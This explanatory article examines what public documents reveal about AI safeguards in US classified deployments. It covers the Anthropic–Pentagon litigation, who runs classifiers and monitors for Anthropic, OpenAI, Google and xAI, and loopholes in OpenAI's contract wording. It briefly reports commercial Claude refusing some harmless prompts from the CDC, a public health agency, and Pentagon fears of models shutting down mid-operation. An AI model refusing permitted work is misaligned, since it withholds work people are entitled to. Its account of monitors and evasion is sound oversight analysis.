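# Judging AI Safeguards in Classified Deployments from Public Documents

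## What is a classified AI deployment, and what keeps outsiders from inspecting it?

A classified AI deployment is an AI model running on a network that a government has approved for secret information. Only people who hold a security clearance and need the information for their work can use the network. Recent American deployments run large language models, the kind of system behind public chatbots. Anthropic was the first company to supply them, followed by a few others, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court issued this ruling in the lawsuit that Anthropic brought after the Pentagon barred it from military work.

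Anthropic and OpenAI have both published red lines, meaning uses they will not support, and both lists include mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the safeguards behind those lines work in classified deployments, because the models run on systems that journalists, academics and ordinary customers can't log in to. The public has company posts, contract excerpts, officials' remarks to reporters and the sworn evidence from the Anthropic lawsuit. How much outsiders can learn from this material depends on what is hidden from them and why.

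### Clearances, networks and air gaps

The United States grades classified information by how much its disclosure could harm national security. The grades, from lowest to highest, are "confidential", "secret" (disclosure could cause serious damage) and "top secret" (disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage). A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a given grade. To see a particular file, the person must also have a "need to know", which means that whoever controls the information agrees that the person's job requires it. For example, an analyst with a top secret clearance who works on Korea has no right to browse the files of an operation in Yemen.

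Companies go through a similar vetting process. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance.

Computer systems also need accreditation, which means that an official examines a system's security controls and accepts, in writing, the risk of running it with information of a certain grade. For cloud services, the Pentagon uses numbered "impact levels". Levels 4 and 5 cover sensitive but unclassified work, and Level 6 covers information up to "secret", as OODA Loop explained when Claude became available at that level. These reviews are slow. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that even installing Microsoft Office "takes months and months and months".

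Many classified networks are also air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet. Data move in and out on physical media or through a few guarded transfer points. A classified "cloud" runs in data centres that a company such as Amazon keeps apart from its commercial ones. The supplier of a public chatbot can read requests as they arrive and change a filter the same afternoon. Behind an air gap, it can do neither unless the customer arranges it. According to AIChief's summary of a sworn declaration by Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive, Anthropic has no remote kill switch and loses all access once a third-party contractor runs Claude on such a system.

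### The path of one request

The military's best-documented route to Claude was through software from Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which the military uses to search and combine its data. Capital Brief, relaying the Washington Post, reported that Maven, with Claude built in, used classified data to suggest and rank targets during the US campaign in Iran. The system has since grown, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

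When Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership in November 2024, they said Claude ran inside Palantir's AI Platform through Amazon SageMaker, a service for hosting models. It ran in a Level 6 environment that Palantir operated with Amazon's support. The announcement did not mention Maven, but it is fairly safe to infer that Claude was deployed there the same way.

Suppose an analyst asks an AI model to summarize last week's reports on a foreign port. The analyst enters the request at a workstation the Pentagon owns, on a network it runs. The network's administrators can record what the analyst types and sends, and federal rules on insider threats have required agencies to monitor users of classified networks since 2012.

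The question then reaches Palantir's software, which finds the relevant reports and combines them with the question into one long text, the prompt. Palantir's system could keep the fullest record of the exchange, including who asked, which documents the software retrieved, and what answer came back. The Pentagon, as the customer, could decide who reads that record.

Next, Amazon's service passes the prompt to the model. In the commercial version of SageMaker, whoever administers the hosting account can turn on an option that saves the model's inputs and outputs. Even with the option off, the cloud operator could log the time and size of each request.

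The model comes last. It computes an answer and retains nothing; deployed Claude models are static files that do not learn from use. Claude Gov, the government variant, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score and stores the score, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the prompts. The answer returns to the analyst by the same route. The analyst may paste it into a report, where it may no longer be traceable to the model. As of March 2026, a person had to pass the output on. Kahn described Claude as closer to a chatbot than to a free-roaming agent, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

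So a record could have been kept in at least three places, all controlled by the government or its contractors. The partnership announcement covers hosting and accreditation but does not mention logging, so it is unclear whether anyone kept a record, for how long, or who reviewed it. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ across Pentagon workspaces, which means Claude's successors won't necessarily be deployed the same way. OpenAI, for example, says it runs the safeguards itself under its arrangement.

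### Safeguards in software and safeguards on paper

The technical safeguards around a model make up its safety stack. The innermost layer is training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests until it routinely declines them. Classifiers form the next layer. They are separate, usually smaller models that check each request or answer and block or flag the ones that look prohibited. Monitoring checks many requests together for patterns that no single request would reveal. People receive the alerts and decide how to respond. In some deployments, these people include forward-deployed engineers, who are cleared employees of the supplier working beside the government customer.

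A usage policy is a set of written rules that the customer agrees to, and the software need not enforce them. The version that covered Claude's military use in January 2026 prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The California court described it as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

Suppose a unit asks a model to build profiles of American protesters from purchased location data. If a classifier recognises the request and can block it, the request fails. If the classifier can only flag the request, it sends an alert, which is useful only if someone is there to receive it. If there is only a usage policy, the model returns the profiles unless its training leads it to refuse. The supplier can then terminate the contract, but it depends on someone else's logs and on a person who knows the policy noticing the breach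 and reporting it.

In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency had done nothing wrong, but the safeguards were triggered by the text of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. National security customers get a different variant, Claude Gov, whose monitor cannot intervene. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov, The Washington Times (2025) reported that the models refuse less when they handle classified material.

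Technical safeguards have a weakness too, because the wording of a request often does not show whether it is legal. A summary of someone's phone records may serve a lawful investigation of a foreign agent or an unlawful one of a neighbour, and the wording a classifier checks would be the same in both cases. The Pentagon has a different objection. It fears that software will stop working in the middle of an operation, and the federal appeals court in Washington took that fear seriously. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly. A classifier is worth more than a contract clause because it can block requests, but that is also the power a military customer least wants to leave with a supplier.

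### Four hidden things, and the reasons for hiding them

"Classified" covers at least four separate things, and the case for secrecy is stronger for some than for others.

The government guards most closely what analysts and commanders ask the models to do. A list of their questions would reveal to an adversary which ports, officers and weapons the United States is watching, and often how it knows about them. Outlines of this use do become public. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon, for example, allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it doesn't show how often anyone used the models for these purposes, or on whom.

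The configuration consists of the model's version, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, the databases and tools it can reach, and the thresholds at which a classifier flags or blocks material. An opponent who knew the thresholds could word material to avoid triggering them, or plant text in documents that the model would later read. The configuration also contains suppliers' trade secrets. A few facts, such as Claude Gov's record-only monitor, became public because Anthropic had to defend itself in court. The government did not dispute them, which makes them more reliable than a company's blog post, but they describe one supplier's product in early 2026.

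Logs inherit the classification of users' prompts and the model's answers. They can also be more sensitive together than individually, since many routine queries may reveal an operation that none of them mentions. They may also contain the names of Americans who appear by chance in foreign intelligence, and publishing those names would harm their privacy. Secrecy restricts more than the public's access, since Anthropic had Top Secret clearance and still could not read the risk scores that its own product's monitor generated.

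The full contract is the hardest of the four to justify hiding. Prices and technical annexes can be commercial secrets, which US freedom-of-information law protects, and an annex might name a unit or a programme. General terms on permitted use reveal much less. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) printed several of the contract's main clauses the day after the company reached the deal, so their wording was probably not very sensitive. But a reader of excerpts cannot check whether a definition or an exception elsewhere in the contract changes what the printed clauses mean.

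### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, calls the combined problem the "double black box." In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she starts with the older box, the secrecy around national security decisions. Congress oversees these decisions with thin staffing and limited expertise, and the courts largely defer to the executive. In a 2026 lecture described in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), Deeks added that members of Congress rely on the executive for their information and that courts have to wait for someone to bring a case. The second box is the AI model, because its users and even its programmers generally cannot trace how it arrived at a recommendation.

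Because the AI is opaque as well as secret, an overseer who gets past the secrecy may find a decision that the officials who made it cannot fully explain. Deeks expects this to worsen four existing difficulties. Unlawful conduct becomes harder to spot, because the overseer must also work out whether a given tool complies with the law. It becomes harder to judge whether a policy is wise without knowing how good the AI's advice was. Blame for a mistake becomes harder to assign when an algorithm's error contributed to it. And the executive, which can already cite classification to avoid giving reasons, can also cite the software's opacity.

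Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes government lawyers, who argued against Anthropic at a July 2026 hearing that AI models are by nature "so staggeringly enormous and opaque". That point applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

For the narrower question of safeguards, the two boxes are not equally important. To learn whether someone made a prohibited request, an overseer needs the logs and the authority to read them, but not a theory of how the model computes. The inner box matters more for predicting whether a model that refused in testing will also refuse next month, on a request that nobody tried. Testing can only partly answer that, but it doesn't require seeing inside the model. Cloud providers and the Pentagon tested each new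 Claude model with prompts that imitate real work and compared its behaviour with baselines and human answers. An outsider's main obstacle is therefore the outer box, which consists of rules that a government can change.

### Chronology

The Pentagon (formally the Department of Defense, and since September 2025 also the Department of War) had been using Claude Gov for about three months when Anthropic announced it on 5 June 2025. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI service contracts include an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for every purpose the law permits. Anthropic would not drop its last two restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for vendors through whom an adversary might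 sabotage military systems. The formal designation followed on 3 March. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February and announced added language on surveillance on 2 March. Google's agreement came in April, and by June the Pentagon was testing OpenAI, Google and xAI models as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the migration, told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned", with the Maven work moved months before. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld, by two votes to one, a parallel designation under a different law. The BBC then reported, in an article carried as Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026),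 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The original target had been the end of August, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

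## What is publicly known about who runs and controls the safeguards?

OpenAI says that it runs the filters around its models on the Pentagon's classified networks and can change them as it sees fit. Anthropic, by contrast, argued in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, that once the Pentagon had Claude running on a classified system, the company could not see the requests, access the filters or shut the model down. Much less is public about Google and xAI.

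The four arrangements compare as follows. The Anthropic row covers early 2026, before the Pentagon stopped using Claude.

| Supplier | Model supplied | Who runs the filters | Who may change them | Does the supplier see requests? | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Gov, through partners' platforms | Not Anthropic; the built-in monitor only records risk scores | Anthropic before delivery, through training; afterwards only by supplying a new model, which the Pentagon tests first | No | Undisputed findings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California; court brief by Anthropic |
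| OpenAI | Safety-trained models, exact variant unclear | OpenAI | OpenAI, at its "full discretion" | Unclear, though its claim to verify use implies some view of them | Company post by OpenAI |
| Google | Gemini, exact variant unclear | Unclear | Google reportedly must help adjust safety settings when the government asks | Unclear | Press reports about the contract |
| xAI | Grok, exact variant unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | News report that the Pentagon was testing its models |

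The evidence behind the rows is uneven. Government lawyers had the chance to challenge Anthropic's account in court, whereas OpenAI's account is its own description of a deal made one day earlier.

### What OpenAI says it controls

OpenAI describes its deployment as cloud-only. The models run in data centres and not on "edge devices", meaning computers in the field, such as one aboard a drone. A model on a drone could work without a connection to OpenAI, which then could not update a filter or notice misuse. The cloud rule makes it harder to use the models in fully autonomous weapons but does not exclude it. OpenAI concludes that its models cannot power such weapons, because the weapons would need a model on board, but a weapon with a data link could act on answers from a distant server.

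OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety stack and will not supply models with the "guardrails off". It also says that its cleared engineers help the government and that cleared safety and alignment researchers are "in the loop". That could mean they read alerts every day or that the Pentagon consults them now and then. OpenAI adds that the researchers will "help improve systems over time", which sounds more like maintenance than live review.

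The boldest claim in OpenAI's post is that the architecture "will enable us to independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, partly because OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers. Verification would require a classifier to flag the request and the alert to reach someone at OpenAI with the right clearance. That person would have to learn enough about the task to tell a lawful search from a forbidden one, and then get permission to tell the company's management, since the fact of the misuse may itself be classified. OpenAI could use the remedy it names, ending the contract, only after all these steps. The post covers only the first step, flagging the request. The verification would be independent of the Pentagon, but OpenAI would still be checking the use of its own product under a contract it presumably wants to keep.

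Two features of the post weaken it as evidence. OpenAI quoted the contract's wording on permitted uses but described the cloud rule, the safety stack and the role of its staff in its own words, so an outsider can't tell whether the contract obliges the Pentagon to leave the filters alone, or how it settles disagreements about them. The post was also partly a plan, and in June the Pentagon was still testing OpenAI's models as replacements for Claude.

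A remark by Defense Secretary Hegseth fits poorly with a broad reading of "full discretion". On 24 February, three days before the OpenAI deal, he told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" his department, according to an account of the meeting that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed. A supplier that alone controls a blocking filter has a small veto, because it can stop requests that the Pentagon considers lawful. Perhaps OpenAI's classifiers only flag requests, or the Pentagon can overrule them, or Hegseth meant military decisions rather than filters, but the public documents don't settle the question.

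Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have excluded military operations from what OpenAI controls. Techdirt, quoting a partial transcript that CNBC had reviewed, reported that he told staff in March that they might approve of one military strike and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." OpenAI could still run filters, but the remark suggests that the cleared staff "in the loop" have no say over missions.

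In February, OpenAI said that other AI companies had cut back their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. Six months later, the California court found much the same about Claude Gov, whose limits on military use were contractual and whose monitor could not block anything. Anthropic's training of the model was still a safeguard, so "mainly" is fair. OpenAI evidently understood its rival's arrangement, but that doesn't confirm OpenAI's description of its own safeguards.

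### Google and xAI

According to press reports rather than a published contract, Google's April 2026 agreement requires the company to help adjust its safety settings when the government asks. If the reports are right, Google's engineers may still make the changes, but the Pentagon decides when to ask for them. It is unclear whether Google can refuse a particular change, or whether a change would apply to one unit or a whole network.

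A duty to help could be fairly routine, since any supplier sometimes has to fix safeguards that block harmless requests, as Anthropic did for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But it could also oblige Google to loosen a filter that was working as intended. The filter would then protect against careless users and outside attackers but not against a decision by the Pentagon itself, which is the case red lines are meant to cover.

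xAI's terms are the least known of the four. By June the Pentagon was testing its models on classified systems, and Hegseth's order of January means that its contract should contain an any-lawful-use clause. Neither fact identifies who operates the filters. It would be a mistake to assume that xAI has none, or to fill the gap with what OpenAI says about itself.

### Anthropic's answer to the appeals court

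In April, the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and directed both sides to explain how Claude operates after deployment. Newsday reported that Anthropic's reply, filed on 22 April, was 96 pages long.

Anthropic said that it has "no back door or remote kill switch". According to the company, its staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to modify a running model, and it cannot push changes that the Pentagon hasn't approved. It also cannot operate or read any classifiers or other monitoring tools on those systems. The company said that, "as a practical matter", it can influence the model's behaviour only before the Pentagon puts the model into operation.

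The lawyers limited these statements to "existing arrangements" and to deployments that reach the military through a partner's platform. The statements therefore don't cover the ordinary commercial Claude or terms that Anthropic might have agreed to later.

Anthropic wrote the brief to win its case. The Pentagon argued that the company could sabotage military software, so Anthropic helped its case each time it disclaimed a power. But the disclaimers also had a drawback for Anthropic, which had told the public that it would not give up its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the brief, it conceded that it could neither enforce those limits nor see whether the Pentagon kept to them.

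The government's response is better evidence than the brief. On 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned in a four-page memorandum that Claude might contain "backdoors" and that Anthropic could disable it in the middle of a military operation. The Pentagon controls access to the networks, so it was well placed to produce an account, a log-in record or an update channel if one existed, but it produced none. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by August the government had "backed away" from the claim and had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it had no technical access.

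### Could Anthropic's engineers see queries?

Michael seems to contradict this in a later declaration to the appeals court, which lists ways Anthropic could keep affecting its models after delivery and refers to "cleared Anthropic engineers". Anthropic did not deny that such engineers might work on a deployed model. It replied that only the Pentagon could give them access, and that they would work under its supervision and for its purposes.

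Both descriptions can be true. A cleared engineer who helps a unit fix a faulty prompt will probably see that prompt, but may not repeat it to uncleared colleagues in San Francisco or put it in a company report. An Anthropic employee could therefore have seen some queries without Anthropic, as a company, having access to them. Enforcing a usage policy depends on the company's access, because a lone engineer sees only the work that the customer brings.

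The difference between products may explain more of the confusion. In commercial Claude, Anthropic's safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Someone who knew the commercial service, or a civilian agency's use of it, could wrongly assume that Anthropic also monitors queries on the classified networks. The court's findings about the monitor concern Claude Gov, which the Pentagon began using only in March 2025, so earlier military use of Claude is less well documented.

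An episode from January 2026 is weak evidence that Anthropic could not monitor Claude's use live. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes press reports, part of the court record, that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic would have had less need to ask Palantir if it could read the prompts, but it could have had other reasons to ask. The California court could not tell from the record whether the executive involved was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. It found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object.

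Michael, by contrast, wrote that the question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would cause its software "to stop working". He also accused the company of wanting an approval role in military decisions. He later traced this to a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies asking for an approval role and says it offered contract language that disclaimed any veto. Even by Michael's account, Anthropic could have refused permission by phone but had no means of stopping a commander who went ahead.

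### The appeals court's broader idea of control

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld the designation without relying on a kill switch. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion began with restrictions inside the model. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what a government user requested. The dispute about the overseas operation then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

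The majority replied to the argument that Anthropic cannot change a deployed model by saying that the company shapes each new version through training. Bot Mutiny quotes a line saying that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The military will want newer models, and whoever trains them decides what they tend to refuse.

This is consistent with the April filing, because Anthropic had said that it could influence Claude before deployment. The company was describing its power over the copy already running, while the judges were concerned with the next version. A supplier with power over a running copy could interfere during a battle, whereas influencing the next version takes months, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test that version before anyone uses it. According to the California court, the government had not explained in its record why such testing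 would fail to expose hidden biases. Testing may well miss a rare behaviour, but the government did not make that argument in that court.

Much of the remaining difference between the two rulings comes from the statutes. The California court applied one about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The appeals court applied a 2018 act that covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" as to skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" as to decline to grant or allow. Neither definition requires a bad motive. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, but its account of the reasoning agrees with other reports. Under these definitions, a supplier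 that trains a model to refuse anything is manipulating it. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower statute, so the two rulings can rest on the same technical facts.

The ruling has some weaknesses as evidence about who controls the safeguards. The majority's example of a task that Anthropic has disabled is making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, which was not in dispute. The California court found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the two limits that were in dispute. Training may still have had an indirect effect. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the court that training makes Claude respect values such as privacy and political freedom, which could lead a model to refuse a surveillance request that no filter blocks. It is unclear how much of that training carries over to Claude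 Gov, since the California court found only that "some" of the commercial product's layers exist there. The best-documented refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the commercial model, not the one the Pentagon used.

The majority also deferred to the executive, saying that the president and the secretary of war "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A court that defers in this way asks whether the secretary had enough support for the decision, without deciding for itself how likely a supplier is to interfere.

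Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant deceptive and subversive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Her warning bears directly on OpenAI. OpenAI says it runs the filters and can update them while the Pentagon is using the model, which would give it far more control than Anthropic ever had. If the Pentagon's real objection were to a supplier's influence, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. Yet the Pentagon agreed to that arrangement on the day Hegseth announced he was blacklisting Anthropic. OpenAI's discretion may be narrower than its post suggests, or the Pentagon may have objected to something else. The government's lawyers support the second explanation.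 In a passage that Anthropic quotes, they told the California court that the government would have taken none of the disputed steps if the company had accepted its term, the any-lawful-use clause. That clause would have left Anthropic's technical control of Claude unchanged. The appeals court also found that Anthropic was excluded because it refused the clause.

### What each side stood to gain, and whom to believe

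OpenAI announced its agreement just after Anthropic had lost the Pentagon's business for defending similar red lines. Some OpenAI employees sympathised with Anthropic, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief from OpenAI and Google staff in Anthropic's support. OpenAI had a strong motive to show that its deal protected the same limits, and faced little risk of an outsider proving it wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a motive to cast doubt on those protections. The technology news site The Information published what it described as a memo he sent to employees on 27 February, hours after the Pentagon had cut ties with Anthropic. In it, he called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater".

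Michael wrote his memorandum three days after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, so he was defending a decision already made. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" on the contract. The California judge found that email hard to reconcile with his description of Anthropic as a hostile company.

While it stands, the appeals ruling gives suppliers a further motive to play down their control over a deployed model when dealing with the Pentagon, even though they benefit from playing it up to the public and their own staff. A supplier's claim is more believable when it goes against the supplier's interests at the time. Anthropic's admission that it could not enforce its red lines partly meets that test, although the admission helped the company in court. OpenAI's claim that it verifies compliance with its own red lines does not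 meet it.

Facts that both sides accepted in court deserve the most trust, because the party with access to the system had the motive and opportunity to correct them. One example is the finding that Anthropic could not see prompts or risk scores. Published contract wording is the next most reliable source. It is good evidence of what the parties agreed, but OpenAI's excerpts don't cover control of the filters. Sworn statements that the other side disputes deserve somewhat less trust. Witnesses risk penalties for lying, but they can still be selective, and Michael's claims about access became narrower once the government had to support them.

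A company's own description of its safeguards ranks below all of these. It comes from people who know the system, but they choose what to include and nobody cross-examines them. Press reports about contracts that the public can't read, such as those about Google, are harder to rank. A reporter who has seen the contract may describe it more accurately than a company post would, but readers can't check whether a paraphrase like "help adjust" left out a condition. Remarks that officials and executives make during a dispute, including leaked ones, rank last.

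A court's opinion is hard to place in this order because it is authoritative on the law but only as reliable on technical matters as the record behind it. Summaries of opinions can also be wrong. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, normally a careful source, states that Judge Henderson dissented because Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk, but she argued that it did not.

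## What does the published contract language forbid and allow?

OpenAI's published clauses allow the Pentagon to use its models for any lawful purpose, and most of their prohibitions repeat existing legal limits. The main exception is a sentence announced on 2 March 2026 about personal data that the government buys from companies. On a generous reading, it bans something that is legal today. OpenAI is the only one of the four suppliers to publish clauses from its classified contract. It released two paragraphs on 28 February and two more sentences on 2 March.

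### "All lawful purposes"

The opening clause permits use "for all lawful purposes", provided that use respects the law, operational needs and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The law is already covered by "lawful", and the Pentagon decides what its operations need. The protocols could matter more, but the excerpt doesn't identify them. OpenAI's filters have some basis in the contract if the protocols include the company's own safety rules, but not if they include only the Pentagon's.

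In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026), a scholar of government procurement law, asked which provision would prevail if a filter blocked a lawful request. The published clauses don't specify. She pointed to a January memo in which Defense Secretary Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She thinks that wording could cover technical filters as well as contract terms. The memo isn't part of OpenAI's contract, but it suggests how the Pentagon would argue.

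During an operation, the government first decides what is lawful, and a supplier can usually object only afterwards. Some of its legal interpretations are secret. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, points out that the executive branch has never published its legal reasons for buying Americans' location data without a warrant, even though the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that electronic location tracking required one. No independent court has ruled on the purchases. A use can therefore count as lawful for years on reasoning that nobody outside the government has examined.

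### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

OpenAI's red line rules out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", but the contract clause bars the model from independently directing such weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The same condition applies to OpenAI's third red line, on high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI's example is a "social credit" system, but the clause covers only decisions that existing rules require a human to approve.

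The policy that matters most here is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy does not prohibit developing or using weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many people mistakenly think the directive bans these fully autonomous weapons.

The directive does require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 US government paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. Human judgment can consist of deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. A commander who releases a drone over a defined area for two hours, knowing that it will choose its own targets there, could satisfy the directive.

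The procedural requirements are more demanding. The Pentagon must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't stay within the limits of time and place that its commander intended, it must break off the attack or request input from an operator. The Pentagon must test the weapon again if the way it operates changes, including through machine learning. Retesting could be a burden for a weapon built on a language model, since suppliers replace these models often.

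Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. One of the officials who must approve development is the under secretary for research and engineering, a post held by Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The deputy secretary can waive the review for "urgent military need", though the Pentagon must now tell Congress about any waiver.

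OpenAI's clause applies where policy requires human control, but the directive requires human judgment. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the directive never triggers the prohibition. A judge might well answer that the drafters used "human control" loosely to mean the judgment the directive requires. Even then, the clause would forbid only weapons that break the Pentagon's own policy.

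The directive also excludes cyber operations, unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. It probably doesn't cover a chatbot that ranks targets for an officer to approve, which is close to how the military reportedly used Claude in Iran. The March amendment did not change the weapons wording.

### Surveillance before and after the amendment

OpenAI's February text required the Pentagon to follow the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and several other authorities when handling private information in intelligence work. These include the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and Executive Order 12333, the presidential order on intelligence activities. The Pentagon must follow all of them with or without a contract.

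One stronger-looking sentence ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" but ended with "as consistent with these authorities", so it arguably still allowed monitoring that follows some legal rule. Laperruque recalls that the government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a provision of FISA. The National Security Agency (NSA) ran that programme, and OpenAI says its contract excludes the NSA, but the example shows how much surveillance can happen under the listed laws.

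The words "private information" left a second gap, because a lawyer can argue that the location records and browsing histories data brokers sell openly are no longer private. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that the government may lawfully buy such data and that having AI analyse it in bulk could amount to mass surveillance. None of the clauses OpenAI published in February explicitly placed mass domestic surveillance outside lawful use, although the company said at the time that its contract did.

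Another February clause forbids domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That act restricts the use of soldiers as police but allows exceptions authorised by Congress, so the clause again follows existing law.

The 2 March amendment is better. Its first sentence bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. In the second, the department "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The amendment drops the word "mass", so deliberately surveilling a single American could be a breach. But sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 3 March that the parties had not formally signed the new language.

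"Intentionally" is the weakest word in the amendment. If an analyst asks for a list of Americans who attended a protest, the intent is plain. Intent is less clear if the military buys worldwide phone location data to look for foreign fighters and the data includes Americans. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one user in a hundred was American, the purchase covered nearly a million Americans, and the military could still say it wasn't looking for them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised the same objection and noted that the government has long described its collection of Americans' communications as incidental.

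Tillipman suggests that the contract could define surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results, or require special handling whenever such results appear. The contract may already do one of these, but neither is in the published text.

### Carson's hostile reading

Brad Carson, a former general counsel and under secretary of the Army, looked for a way round the amendment by imagining himself as an "evil" Pentagon lawyer. Zvi Mowshowitz reprints the exercise in *A Tale of Three Contracts*. Carson notes that the amendment cites FISA, which defines surveillance as using a device to acquire the contents of communications. Analysing location records the government has already bought acquires nothing in that sense, so on this reading the Pentagon's promise not to conduct "surveillance" through purchased data prohibits nothing.

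This has some precedent. According to Laperruque, the government has argued for over a decade that searching its databases for a particular American is not surveillance, because only the original targeting and collection count as surveillance.

But the amendment also prohibits "tracking" and "monitoring", and Carson admits that these words are harder for his imaginary lawyer to get around. The lawyer's argument is that both words imply persistence and that tracking needs a target. On that reading, the Pentagon could still run single searches with no named target, such as who visited a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York, or who carried a Samsung phone near a certain street on 2 March.

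The argument works better for some searches than for others. A search for everyone near a street corner on one afternoon returns a snapshot, which is hard to call tracking. A search for everywhere one phone went last year returns a year of somebody's movements, so "tracking" should cover it even though it is a single search. Repeated snapshots must become monitoring at some point, and a language model can easily run thousands of them. The published text doesn't specify that point, and Laperruque found that the laws the contract cites don't generally define "tracking" or "monitoring."

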